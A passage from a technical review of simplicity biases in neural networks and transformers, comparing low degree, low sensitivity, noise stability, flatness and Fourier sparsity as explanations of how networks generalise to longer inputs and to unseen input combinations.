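| 9 | 85% | 4.0 million |
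| 10 | 94% | 1.0 million |
| 15 | 100% | 0 |

With r = 10, the minimum-degree interpolator equals about 1.6 million on the string of fifteen -1s, where the parity is -1. As r fell, the network's coefficient on the full parity shrank and its low-degree coefficients grew, as the theory predicts. But the network's full-parity coefficient shrank gradually, while the interpolator has no full-parity term for any r below 15. So at the larger values of r the network learned a mixture of the full parity and low-degree terms, like the MLPs in the earlier 15-bit experiments. The random-features theorem doesn't cover this target either, since the parity depends on every bit.

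### Positions that never vary

Chen and colleagues instead model short training inputs as strings that vary only in the first few positions and have +1 in every later position. The minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on the later positions, so it fails on every target that does.

The two models of length can give opposite results for the same target. If the target is x1 + x2 + ... + xn, strings with at most one -1 determine it, because each bit takes both values somewhere in training. With frozen positions, the learner gets the sum wrong as soon as a new position matters, however long the training strings are. A few long examples can repair this. For a target of degree 1, one string in which a new position is -1 determines the weight of that position. Earlier work found that a small fraction of long sequences in pretraining greatly improves length generalisation. Chen and colleagues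 give a similar explanation for this, that the overly simple interpolator no longer fits the training data.

Without long examples, the learner needs a built-in assumption about the new positions. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the target 4x1 + 3x2, where x2 is frozen at +1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is 4x1 + 3. If a random features model instead receives only 0.8x1 + 0.6x2, the only degree-1 fit is five times this input, which equals the target. The example as printed also gives the model the perpendicular combination 0.6x1 - 0.8x2, but with both available, the fit with the smallest squared coefficients is again 4x1 + 3. The projection therefore has to keep only the first combination, and choosing that combination requires knowing the ratio of the two weights in advance.

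In a transformer, position embeddings can supply such an assumption. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified attention model that outputs a weighted sum of the bits, with weights that depend only on positions. The model is given the position where the string ends. With absolute embeddings, each position has its own learned vector. If training starts from very small values, the weight between any two positions beyond the training length ends at zero, so the model can't extend a rule that uses them. With relative embeddings, the weight depends only on the distance between a bit and the end of the string, so the model can reuse what it learned on short strings. It succeeds exactly when every distance that the target uses also occurs in training. For example, it can learn to return the second-to-last bit by training on strings of a few bits, but to return the bit seven places before the end,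 it needs training strings of at least eight bits. For each length, the model's output is linear in the bits, so it can't compute a parity of three or more bits with either kind of embedding.

Relative embeddings were not enough for ordinary transformers to handle longer inputs when the data format hid the relevant distances. A transformer with relative embeddings, trained to copy strings of length 1 to 5, failed on lengths 6 to 10. Chen and colleagues designed a variant that compares distances from marker symbols, such as the equals sign, and it copied the longer strings correctly.

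### The shortest program

Some transformers use bits that never varied in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on the AND of 20 bits, with the last five always true. Half of the training examples were the all-true string, and the rest had a single false among the first 15 bits, so there were only 16 different strings. The test strings had a single false among the last five bits, and the transformer answered all of them correctly.

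The minimum-degree interpolator can't do this. With true as -1, it is

14 + x1 + x2 + ... + x15,

which equals -1 at the all-true string and +1 at each of the other 15 training strings. Changing one of the last five bits has no effect on it, so it answers true for every test string. Half of the test strings are all true, which gives it an accuracy of 50 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, in a small language called RASP-L. Each line of a RASP-L program fits into at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions, such as finding the next one. One line is enough for AND, because the attention layer can search the whole string for a false. A program that ignored the last five bits would be longer and would fit the training data no better. They note that neither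 this intuition nor the experimental result holds for MLPs.

The proposal also held for seven other tasks. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on the four tasks with short RASP-L programs: counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying strings without repeated symbols. They did not generalise on addition, parity, or copying with repeated symbols, for which Zhou and colleagues found no simple program. On parity, accuracy was at chance for strings five or more symbols longer than those in training. A program without loops would have to count the -1s and then decide whether the total is even, and on longer strings the total can exceed any that occurred in training. But the proposal is hard to apply in advance, because finding the shortest program for a training set is probably intractable.

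Abbe and colleagues reply that such cases arise only when nearly every input bit matters. Their evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which a transformer recovered a four-bit parity until the input included a few irrelevant bits. This is plausible, but the experiment used a parity instead of AND. It also used a transformer in which every position attends to all others, whereas Zhou and colleagues used causal attention. The shortest-program account also seems to predict the change. If irrelevant bits are sometimes false in training, a program that searches the whole string for a false no longer fits the data. The program must single out the relevant positions, and including the five constant ones no longer makes it shorter.

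The reply also weakens the explanation for parity, because a parity of all n bits depends on every bit and so is one of the cases the reply sets aside. The 15-bit experiment avoids this problem by using an MLP. Both accounts predict that transformers will fail at parity on longer strings, so that failure doesn't show which is right.

### Tasks with the same degree and different outcomes

AND, OR, majority and parity on n bits all have degree n, so if networks extend some of them to longer strings better than others, degree cannot explain the difference. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers with causal attention on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, with five runs of each combination. They counted a task as solved if at least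 one trained model scored above 90 per cent at every length up to 256, with accuracy rescaled so that chance is zero.

AND, OR and majority passed, and parity failed. The minimum-degree interpolator would not extend the first three to longer inputs. If we treat the missing positions as frozen, it ignores everything after position 32. Under the other definition of length, its answers for OR depend on whether r is odd or even. Strings with at most one -1 have the same OR and the same parity, so for r = 1 both targets have the fit 1 - 2s, whose sign is the correct OR at every length. Setting r = 2 adds the strings with two -1s to the training data and changes the fit for OR to s² - 3s + 1, which is positive, wrongly meaning false, for every s from 3 upwards.

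One good model out of 135 is enough to meet the criterion, so the results show what transformers can learn, not what they usually learn. Position encoding mattered a great deal, and no single encoding worked for every task in the wider set that Altabaa and colleagues tested.

The parity result is weak evidence about which interpolator transformers prefer, because the networks did not fit even the short strings. Trained on 65,536 examples of 8 bits, they reached only 50 to 59 per cent accuracy on the training data, although there are only 256 such strings. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to a difficulty in optimisation. Paren's transformers did learn parities on inputs of up to 16 bits, though larger samples slowed their training. Altabaa's transformers learned parities of a few fixed positions more easily, but at 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. At least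 one model trained on shorter strings also extended such parities to 256 bits. The added bits do not affect these parities, so the low-degree function is the correct one.

Large pretrained models behaved differently from small ones. Altabaa and colleagues had five large models answer without intermediate reasoning, and the models handled AND on 128-bit strings but majority only on short ones.

### How long must training strings be?

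A polynomial of degree at most r is determined by its values on strings with at most r bits equal to -1. Researchers have recently looked for a similar threshold for transformers, meaning a length such that any two models of a given size that agree on all strings up to that length also agree on longer ones. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) studies a learner that picks the simplest program that fits its training data. The programs are written in C-RASP, a language that moves information between positions only by counting how many earlier positions meet a condition. The paper gives computable thresholds for programs with one layer and for some with two. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the model for C-RASP programs of unrestricted depth or for transformers with more than two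 layers.

A computable threshold does exist if the numbers inside the transformer have fixed precision, as they do on real hardware. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves this for causal transformers without position embeddings. As such a transformer reads a string, its internal state can change only a limited number of times and never returns to an earlier state. The same is true of the joint state of two transformers running side by side, which can change at most C times. If the two disagree on some long string, deleting every symbol that leaves the joint state unchanged gives a string of at most C symbols on which they still disagree. So if they agree on all strings of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. For strings of bits, one of the paper's two bounds on C grows as the square of the number of layers.

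OR fits this description because its state changes once, at the first true bit. The theorem does not cover parity or majority on strings of unlimited length, because parity's state switches back and forth between even and odd, and majority requires an unlimited count.

Henry and colleagues also show how training length trades off against the number of examples. Their bound on the error for long strings is inversely proportional to m · p, where p is a lower bound on the chance that a training string is long enough to be informative. For random bits, p is the probability of at least C heads in as many fair coin tosses as the maximum training length. If C = 15, p is 1 in 32,768 for training strings of up to 15 bits and 57 per cent for strings of up to 30 bits. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of examples the bound requires by a factor of about 19,000. Longer strings help little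 beyond that, because p cannot exceed 1. The proof assumes an idealised learner, which either picks any transformer that fits the sample or draws one at random from those that do, so it does not show that gradient descent behaves the same way. In experiments on strings five times longer than those in training, longer training strings also worked better than more numerous short ones with the same total number of symbols.

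## Is degree the right measure of what networks prefer?

Transformers generalise to longer strings on AND and majority but not on parity, although all three functions have degree n. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures of the simplicity networks favour, based on how easily the output changes, how flat the training loss is around the solution, and how many monomials the function has. On most tasks these measures and degree identify the same functions as simple, so comparing them requires tasks where they disagree.

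### Inputs with more than two symbols

For bits, switching from 0/1 to ±1 does not change the degree. With three symbols, the degree depends on which number stands for which symbol. Suppose a function returns -1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. If A, B and C are coded as -1, 0 and 1, the function has degree 1. Swapping the codes for A and B gives the same function degree 2, because no straight line fits its three values.

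Pushkin and colleagues studied how the coding affects random features models. One of their codings represents q symbols as the q-th roots of unity, which are complex numbers spaced equally around the unit circle. For q = 2 these are +1 and -1, so the coding extends the one for bits. The researchers proved that if the target depends on a fixed number of inputs, the learned function approaches the lowest-degree polynomials that fit the training data as the number of neurons and then the number of inputs grow. The proof for bits carries over because different monomials in roots of unity are still uncorrelated, so each monomial has its own penalty.

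Integer codings lack this property. For example, x² is always positive or zero, so it overlaps with the constant. Suppose that x1 is always 1 in training, the other inputs take at least three values each, and the target is the constant 1. That constant is also the fit of lowest degree, but a random features model with the activation (1 + z)² learns

0.4·x1 + 0.6.

The activation produces squares of the inputs. For bits these squares are all 1, so the model can build a constant with a small penalty by giving every neuron the same output weight. With three or more values the squares vary, and the output weights have to cancel them. For large n, the penalty is then about n·c²/6 for a constant of size c and about n·c²/4 for c·x1. The two coefficients must add up to 1, and the total penalty is smallest when the constant and the coefficient of x1 are in the ratio 6 to 4.

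A simulation with 15 inputs and 1,024 neurons gave coefficients of 0.37 on x1 and 0.62 on the constant. The result also depends on the activation function. The sigmoid put 99 per cent on the constant and ReLU only 56 per cent, while (1 + z)⁴ produced a quadratic function. The tendency towards low degree does sometimes hold. When the target was x1x2 and at least one factor was always 1, all four activations tested came close to x1 + x2 - 1.

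Pushkin and colleagues also proved that very small random weights restore the tendency toward low degree for any real inputs, provided that the activation is a polynomial with no missing powers. In simulations with small weights, networks with ReLU still did not show the tendency, but networks with ReLU minus 1 did. They suspect this is because ReLU equals 0 at 0, which corresponds to a missing constant term.

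Transformers gave mixed results. On inputs from -2 to 2 with x1 fixed at 1, a transformer learned the constant target and ignored x1. But when 15 inputs took the values -1, 0 and 1, and the target was x1x2 with at least one factor always equal to 1, the coefficients settled close to

(x1 + x2 - x1² + x1x2 - x2² + x1²x2²)/2.

This polynomial has degree 4, but at all nine pairs of values it equals the smaller of x1 and x2. These are its values at the pairs that never occurred in training:

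| x1 | x2 | Target x1x2 | Lowest-degree fit, x1 + x2 - 1 | Polynomial the transformer approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| 0 | -1 | 0 | -2 | -1 |
| -1 | 0 | 0 | -2 | -1 |
| -1 | -1 | 1 | -3 | -1 |

The rule "take the smaller input" is simple but has a high degree. The learning rate was ten times the rate that had led to the minimum-degree interpolator on bits. At the lower rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but the coefficient on x1x2 looked likely to remain the largest.

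### Low sensitivity

Average sensitivity, or total influence, is the sum of the monomials' degrees, each weighted by its squared coefficient. A few high-degree monomials with tiny coefficients barely affect this sum, although they determine the degree of the function.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. Transformers with random weights computed less sensitive functions than random LSTMs, and trained transformers also tended towards low-sensitivity functions. In 2024, Hahn and Rofin showed that transformers struggle to learn highly sensitive functions such as parity, even though a transformer with the right weights can compute them. Also in 2024, Vasudeva and colleagues used average sensitivity to track progress during grokking.

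This preference can make transformers robust to wrong labels, but *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that it hurts them when the inputs are noisy. If each bit flips with probability (1 - ρ)/2, the correlation between a parity of k bits and its label shrinks to ρ^k, so the evidence is weaker for sensitive functions than for less sensitive ones. In the paper's experiments with noisy inputs, LSTMs generally failed, and whether transformers succeeded depended on the function.

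Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that a related bias exists before any training. They considered each string's sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer. Their transformer reads n bits and answers at an end marker, where its output must be above a fixed positive threshold for true or below the negative of that threshold for false.

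With bounded weights, attention spreads over the whole input, so each of the n bits contributes a share of order 1/n to the result. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, can magnify the effect of flipping one bit. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, which also limits the magnification. With this limit, no single flip can move the output from one threshold to the other once the input is long enough for the given weights, so the transformer can only compute a constant function.

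Without the added constant, the magnification has no limit. However, it is large only when the entries of a vector are nearly equal, and for any given string only a small volume of weight settings produces such a vector. Kövér and colleagues add up these small probabilities over many strings and all lengths. They conclude that a random transformer of width w with L layers has, with probability 1, at least

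n^((w - 1)/(2L) - 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length n. It therefore cannot compute a function with fewer such strings at those lengths.

This excludes the parity of any k bits, including all n, because every string has sensitivity k. It also excludes the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. That function has degree 1 and average sensitivity 1, so it is about as simple as a function can be by either measure. Majority has degree n and a higher average sensitivity, but the theorem does not exclude it. Only nearly balanced strings have non-zero sensitivity, and on 101 bits they are about 16 per cent of the total. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that weights computing majority fill a positive share of the space of all weights.

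The bias is not simply due to how common insensitive functions are. About 37 per cent of uniformly random functions on many bits have no string of sensitivity 0, whereas a random transformer on long enough inputs always has some.

The theorem applies only to long enough strings, and the required length may be very large. For width 512 and six layers, the exponent is about 37.6, and the guaranteed number of strings exceeds the total number of strings until n reaches about 310. The required length also depends on the weights. In experiments on 100-bit strings, every trained model learned the first-bit function and majority perfectly, while models trained on parity did not reach the right sensitivities. The theorem is about random weights. Extending it to trained weights relies on an analogy with Bayesian learning, in which a function with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever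 the data, but gradient descent is not exactly Bayesian.

### Noise stability

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* proposes noise stability instead of average sensitivity, partly because average sensitivity assumes inputs are bits that can be flipped, while a network's internal signals are real numbers. Noise stability can be defined for real inputs by adding Gaussian noise to all of them at once.

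The paper's other reason is that average sensitivity fails to explain how few tokens (words or pieces of words) determine a language model's output. By a theorem of Ehud Friedgut, a true-or-false function with total influence I agrees, on all but a share ε of inputs, with a function of at most 2^(C·I/ε) bits, for some constant C. For 256-token inputs to GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, the paper uses this theorem to calculate that at most 1,024 tokens can each have at least a tenth of the total influence, but finds only 5 to 10. That comparison is weak evidence, because the influences add up to the total, so at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of it in any model. The measurements do show that influence is concentrated, with the first and last tokens consistently the most influential.

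Noise stability can also give a better bound on the weight at high degrees. Suppose that a function with total weight 1 has stability 1 - δ. Every unit of weight at degree t or above lowers the stability by at least 1 - ρ^t, so the weight there is at most δ/(1 - ρ^t). At ρ = 0.9, a stability of 0.99 leaves at most 1.3 per cent of the weight at degree 15 and above. For four language models, the paper compared this kind of bound with the one from total influence:

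| Model | Bound on weight at degree 15 and above, from noise stability | Same bound, from total influence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

Both columns are upper limits, so the smaller number is more informative, but neither is a measurement of the weight itself.

Total influence and noise stability differ most on very large monomials, because a monomial's contribution to total influence keeps growing with its size, while the stability it loses can never exceed its weight. Compare a single bit with a function that has 1 per cent of its weight on a 100-bit monomial and the rest on the constant. Both have total influence 1, but at ρ = 0.9 the single bit loses 10 per cent of its weight to noise, and the other function loses 1 per cent.

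The paper also reports training a transformer with an extra loss term that rewards similar outputs on an input and a noisy copy of it. With this term, the network generalised on addition modulo 113 after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. The speed-up was similar on parities of two or three bits with some wrong labels, and on a small language-modelling dataset the network reached high accuracy in about 75 per cent fewer steps.

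Parities are the least stable functions of their degree, so the parity result doesn't show that networks end up with stable functions. Without the extra term, the network's stability fell during training until it matched the target's. A possible explanation for the speed-up is that a memorised table of examples is even less stable than a small parity, so the extra term penalises memorising more than learning the rule.

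### Flat solutions with few terms

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* measures simplicity in the network's weights instead of its outputs. Sharpness is the sum over all weights of the second derivative of the training loss, and a solution is flat if its sharpness is low. Flatness matters for generalisation because a flat solution still works when its weights are specified only roughly, so specifying them takes less information from the training data. PAC-Bayes theory uses this idea to bound the test error.

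The paper builds a transformer by hand for any function that is a sum of s monomials of d bits each, with positive coefficients and s at most n:

1. An attention layer assigns one position to each monomial. That position attends almost equally to the monomial's d bits and almost not at all to the others, so it computes the share of these bits that are true.
2. A small MLP with 4(d + 1) neurons works as a lookup table. It turns each of the d + 1 possible shares into 1 if the number of true bits is even and 0 if it is odd.
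3. Another attention layer adds up the results with the right coefficients.

Neighbouring shares are only 1/d apart, but the lookup table must jump between 0 and 1 from one to the next. The slopes inside the MLP therefore grow with d, which makes the output more sensitive to changes in the weights. The sharpness of the construction is at most 2G, where

G = 4 + 4s(2 + d + 32d² + 32d³),

so it grows as s · d³. For ten monomials, G is about 15,500 at degree 2 and 103,000 at degree 4.

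To apply the bound to a trained network, the paper assumes that the network fits the training data exactly and that its sharpness (averaged over small random changes to the weights) and the overall size of its weights are no larger than those of the construction. Training that penalises both quantities does not guarantee this, since it could reduce one at the expense of the other. The paper tested the assumption on 20-bit inputs with 8,192 training examples, using functions of degree 1 to 5 with up to 20 monomials. The trained networks' sharpness and weights were both about a hundred times smaller than the construction's, though few of the networks resembled the construction internally. Their generalisation error rose faster than linearly with degree, and more steeply for functions with more monomials, as the bound predicts.

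The paper's main numerical example is a weighted sum of ten 2-bit parities that together cover 20 bits, such as x1x2, x3x4, ..., x19x20. The semi-analytic form of the bound uses a value measured on the hand-built network for one term, and the paper describes it as non-vacuous (low enough to be informative) at 8,192 samples. The fully analytic form uses a proven limit on that term instead and needs about 2 billion samples, roughly 2,000 times the number of different 20-bit strings.

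Even the semi-analytic bound is loose. For a million samples, the paper bounds the error at 0.33, compared with 1.01 from an earlier method based only on the size of the weights. With 8,192 samples, the same formula gives about 1.2, even without the measured term. Always predicting the average would give an error of at most about 1 on targets of the size the paper assumes. Solving linear equations for the coefficients would find a degree-2 function on 20 bits exactly with at most about 840 random samples on average. The bound is useful for how it grows with s and d.

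The function with the fewest monomials can differ from the one with the lowest degree. Suppose the target is the parity of four bits and the training data lacks the input where all four equal -1. The minimum-degree interpolator then replaces the parity's single monomial with 14 monomials of lower degree and a constant. Summing d³ over the monomials, where d is a monomial's degree, gives 64 for the parity and 160 for the interpolator, so the correct function has the lower total. None of the transformer experiments described so far covers this case, and the theorem requires positive coefficients, whereas some of the interpolator's are negative.

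### One bias for many tasks?

If a network's preference depends on its activation function, a single architecture may not suit every task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* They replaced the nonlinear functions in a transformer's MLP and attention layers with adjustable curves and tuned the curves for one task on held-out data. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch on the same task or another.

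On small algorithmic tasks, the tuned versions learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard transformer, and their results varied less between runs. A version tuned on longer strings also copied strings of unseen length more accurately, though far from perfectly.

These gains seldom carried over to other tasks, and when they did, the tasks were mostly closely related, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many tuned versions did worse on other tasks than the standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over well from one dataset to another.

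The standard transformer's bias therefore seems nearly suitable for language but far from suitable for arithmetic, at least in networks this small. Teney and colleagues did not look for a single architecture that suits several algorithmic tasks, so the conflict between tasks may be avoidable. They compared accuracy and speed, which does not show what kind of function each version favours.

### Observations that separate the measures

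In some of the best-known experiments on missing combinations, preferring low degree and preferring low sensitivity lead to outputs that differ only in size. For example, when the target is x1x2 and (-1, -1) is missing, both lead to outputs with the sign of OR. The table compares the predictions on this task and four others.

| Task | Lowest degree | Lowest average sensitivity | Result for transformers |
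|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 with x1 frozen: coefficient left on x1x2 | 0 | 1/3 | Close to 0 when every position attends to all others |
| x1x2 with (-1, -1) missing: output at that input | -3 | -1 | Close to -3 for Abbe and colleagues, about -1.4 for Ma and colleagues |
| AND of 20 bits, the last five always true in training | Ignores the last five bits | Uses all 20 bits | Used all 20 bits |
| x1x2 on the values -1, 0 and 1, at least one factor always 1 | x1 + x2 - 1 | The smaller of x1 and x2, tied with other rules | The smaller of x1 and x2 |
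| Majority and parity of 100 bits | Equally hard, both of degree 100 | Majority much easier, about 8 against 100 | Learned majority but not parity |

The frozen-bit task is the best evidence for degree. A preference for low sensitivity would leave a third of the coefficient on the larger monomial, but the transformers left almost none. The AND task favours sensitivity. The AND of all 20 bits is true at only one input, so 20 pairs of neighbouring inputs have different answers, the fewest possible for a function that is not constant. The AND of the first 15 bits has 480 such pairs. The shortest-program account predicts the same result, so the task does not distinguish between the two. With inputs of -1, 0 and 1, no rule that fits the training data and outputs only those values changes less than "take the smaller input" when one input is redrawn at random.

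A single bit is simpler than majority by degree, average sensitivity and noise stability, but majority is simpler by the measure Kövér and colleagues use, the number of strings with sensitivity 0. Transformers learned both functions at 100 bits, so an experiment would need much longer strings to show which ranking is right.

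## When does preferring low degree help, and when does it hurt?

Preferring low degree helps when nearly all of the target's Fourier weight is at low degrees, because the learner can skip millions of coefficients that are close to zero. When the target has substantial weight at high degrees, the learner misses it, and by Parseval's identity the mean squared error is at least as large as the missing weight. The coding of the inputs also matters, because a target can have a low degree in one set of variables and a high degree in another.

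### A target with equal weight at five degrees

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer*, built targets for which the guess of low degree is wrong. Each target was a function of 10 bits with five monomials, one of each degree from 1 to 5, all with the same coefficient, so degrees 4 and 5 have 40 per cent of the weight. They trained a five-layer MLP on 200 random inputs out of the 1,024 possible, and computed all 1,024 of the network's Fourier coefficients after each pass through the training data. They averaged the results over 125 runs, using five targets, five training samples per target and five random seeds per sample.

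The network learned the monomials in order of degree and never fully learned those of the highest degree. It also learned monomials that the target does not contain. At degrees 2 and 3, its weight kept growing during training while the error first fell and then rose, so the extra weight went to the wrong monomials. The pattern was the same with samples of 100, 300 and 400 inputs, although larger samples moved some weight towards the higher degrees.

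The false terms may arise because there are more low-degree monomials than labels. On 10 bits there are 386 monomials of at most four bits, so some weighted sum of them almost certainly fits any 200 labels exactly, even if a five-bit monomial helped to produce those labels. A learner that prefers low degree can therefore replace the five-bit monomial with a weighted sum of smaller ones that matches it on the sample but not elsewhere. The minimum-degree interpolator made the same kind of replacement when one combination of bits was missing from training, whereas here a random 80 per cent of the cube is missing.

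### Preferring few monomials

Gorji and colleagues counteracted the preference for small monomials by adding a penalty to the training loss that favours functions with few monomials. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the network's Fourier coefficients, so it treats monomials of every size alike. A function with a single coefficient of 1 has a sum of 1, while a function with 100 coefficients of 0.1, whose squares also add up to 1, has a sum of 10.

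Aghazadeh and colleagues proposed this penalty in 2021. Computing it exactly requires evaluating the network on all 2^n inputs at every training step, which is impractical for more than about 20 bits.

Hashing reduces the number of inputs to 2^b, where the user chooses b. At each training step, the method draws b random strings and multiplies together the strings in every subset, bit by bit, which gives 2^b strings (the empty subset gives the string of all +1s). Monomials that agree on each of the b random strings also agree on all the products, so the network's outputs on these products do not distinguish them, and they form a bucket. A Walsh-Hadamard transform of the 2^b outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each bucket, and the penalty adds up the absolute values of these sums.

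For example, take the majority of three bits and let b = 1, with the random string (-1, -1, +1). The method needs the function's values only at this string and at (+1, +1, +1), where they are -1 and 1. The monomials 1, x3, x1x2 and x1x2x3 equal 1 at both inputs and form the first bucket. The other four change sign and form the second. The first bucket's coefficients add up to half the sum of the two values, which is 0, and the second's add up to half their difference, which is 1. Both totals are correct, but the first bucket contains the coefficients 1/2 and -1/2, which cancel. The penalty is therefore 1, although the absolute values of majority's coefficients add up to 2.

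Such collisions become rarer as b grows, and the method draws new strings at every step, so the same monomials rarely collide for long. If a target has 25 monomials, each shares its bucket with another at most 19 per cent of the time for b = 7 and about 2 per cent for b = 10. With b = 10, the penalty requires 1,024 network outputs per step, whether the input has 25 bits or 100.

On the 10-bit targets, the exact penalty recovered all five monomials from 200 examples. The hashed version came closer to this result as b rose from 5 to 8, and it suppressed many of the false low-degree terms. On the five correct monomials, the ordinary network was more accurate than the hashed version with 100 examples and about as accurate with 400. Over all 1,024 coefficients, the ordinary network was always less accurate because of its false terms.

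The researchers then tried targets with 25 monomials of one to five bits on inputs of 25, 50 and 100 bits. For n = 100 there are 79 million such monomials, and the samples ranged from 2,500 to 20,000 examples. At every input length and sample size, the network with the hashed penalty explained more of the variance on new inputs than the ordinary network. A faster approximation by Aghazadeh and colleagues seldom beat the ordinary network and took far longer to train.

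### Measured functions

Gorji and colleagues also used four real datasets, all with inputs coded as bits:

| Dataset | Output | Input bits | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | Brightness of a fluorescent protein with 13 variable sites | 13 | 40 to 200 |
| SGEMM | Running time of a matrix multiplication on a graphics chip with 14 settings | 40 | 40 to 200 |
| GB1 | Fitness of a protein domain with four variable sites | 80 | 200 to 2,000 |
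| avGFP | Brightness of a green fluorescent protein with mutations at 236 sites | 236 | 200 to 2,000 |

On nearly every dataset and sample size, the network with the hashed penalty predicted new cases better than the ordinary network, two kinds of decision-tree ensemble and a sparse linear model. The margin was sometimes smaller than on the synthetic targets.

The experiments used more data than the training sets alone. The researchers chose the penalty strength, the value of b and when to stop training by checking the error on a validation set, which contained half of the data not used for training. For Entacmaea, the validation set had about 4,000 measurements, while the training set had at most 200. The other methods also had a validation set, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a laboratory with only 200 measurements in total would probably get worse predictions.

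The Entacmaea dataset is the most informative about degree because Poelwijk and colleagues (2019) measured all 8,192 combinations of its 13 sites, so its expansion can be computed exactly. The table shows how the weight of its 100 largest coefficients is spread across degrees, alongside the 10-bit synthetic targets.

| Degree | Synthetic targets | Entacmaea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 76.2% |
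| 3 | 20% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.5% |

About 90 per cent of the weight lies at degrees 1 and 2, although Gorji and colleagues emphasise that degrees 3 and 4 together have a weight comparable to that of degree 1. Only 92 monomials have at most two bits, so a learner that assumes degree 2 can estimate all of their coefficients from 200 measurements and miss only about a tenth of the weight. The preference for low degree is mostly right for this protein, which probably explains part of the smaller margin on real data. Still, Poelwijk and colleagues found that about 80 coefficients, 1 per cent of the total, explain 96 per cent of the variance in brightness, and several of those have a high degree. One protein is too little evidence to show what is typical of proteins or genes.

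In another test, Gorji and colleagues compared degree and size as guides to which coefficients to keep. They fitted ensembles of decision trees to Entacmaea and SGEMM almost perfectly and converted the trees into Fourier expansions. Deleting the smallest coefficients first gave better predictions on new data than deleting the highest-degree ones first.

For Entacmaea, this result follows almost directly from Parseval's identity, because the data cover the whole cube evenly and deleting the smallest coefficients loses the least weight. SGEMM is a better test because the identity does not apply there. Its encoding uses one bit per option of each setting, so the data fill only a small part of the 40-bit cube. Both tests assume that the learner knows all the coefficients. A learner with 100 examples does not, so it needs a rule for choosing which coefficients to consider, such as preferring those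 of low degree.

### Recovering hidden variables

A preference for low degree might also help a learner find better variables. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* studies a model in which h hidden bits z1, ..., zh generate an observed string x of n bits, and different hidden strings always generate different x. The learner must solve many tasks, each a function of x. It can solve each task directly from x, or first compute h new bits from x and solve all the tasks from those. Among the solutions that fit every task perfectly, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of degrees over all the functions it uses.

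The paper's experiments have ten hidden and ten observed bits. The first five observed bits are x1 = z1, x2 = z1z2 and so on up to x5 = z1z2z3z4z5. Each later observed bit is a product of five neighbouring hidden bits, ending with x10 = z6z7z8z9z10. The task z9z10 has degree 2 in the hidden bits but degree 4 in the observed bits, where it is x3x5x8x10. The task x10 has degree 1 in the observed bits and degree 5 in the hidden bits.

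Computing all ten hidden bits from x adds 28 to the solution's total degree (z10, for example, equals x4x5x9x10 and adds 4). The paper proves that for a single task, the direct solution's total degree is never higher than that of a solution using the hidden bits. With several tasks, the 28 is added only once, so the hidden bits give a lower total for 15 tasks like z9z10, since they reduce the degree of each by 2.

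This explains why a learner would share variables between tasks, but not which variables it would find. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all functions of the hidden bits, the average complexity per task is the same for every set of variables that keeps all the information. The outcome changes when simple tasks are more common than in a uniform sample. Suppose each task has a random maximum degree, with every value from 1 to h possible, and is a random function of the hidden bits of at most that degree. The paper proves that, as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the simplest solution recovers the hidden bits, though their order and signs may change.

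A case with three hidden bits from the paper shows the idea. Compare the hidden bits with the new bits

w1 = z1, w2 = z1z2, w3 = z1z3,

which contain the same information.

| Task | In the new bits | Degree in the hidden bits | Degree in the new bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | w1 | 1 | 1 |
| z2 | w1w2 | 1 | 2 |
| z3 | w1w3 | 1 | 2 |
| z1z2 | w2 | 2 | 1 |
| z1z3 | w3 | 2 | 1 |
| z2z3 | w2w3 | 2 | 2 |
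| z1z2z3 | w1w2w3 | 3 | 3 |

Both columns of degrees add up to 12, so neither set of variables is better over all seven tasks. But on the three single-bit tasks, the degrees add up to 3 for the hidden bits and 5 for the new bits.

The general proof counts functions, treating their number as finite because computers store numbers with limited precision. A change of variables turns different functions into different functions. If it turns one of the functions of degree at most k into a function of degree above k, the new function takes the place of one with degree at most k, and the sum of the degrees rises. The sum can therefore never fall below its value for the hidden bits. For k = 1, it stays the same only if every new variable is a hidden bit or its negation.

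The three-bit case also shows why the theorem needs tasks of degree 1. Every monomial of at most two hidden bits is a monomial of at most two new bits, and vice versa, so tasks of degree 2 or 3 cannot distinguish the hidden bits from the new ones. But a task of degree 1 is a hidden bit or a weighted sum of hidden bits, so some training labels reveal quite directly what the learner should discover. The researchers conjecture that such tasks are unnecessary in many settings with more hidden bits.

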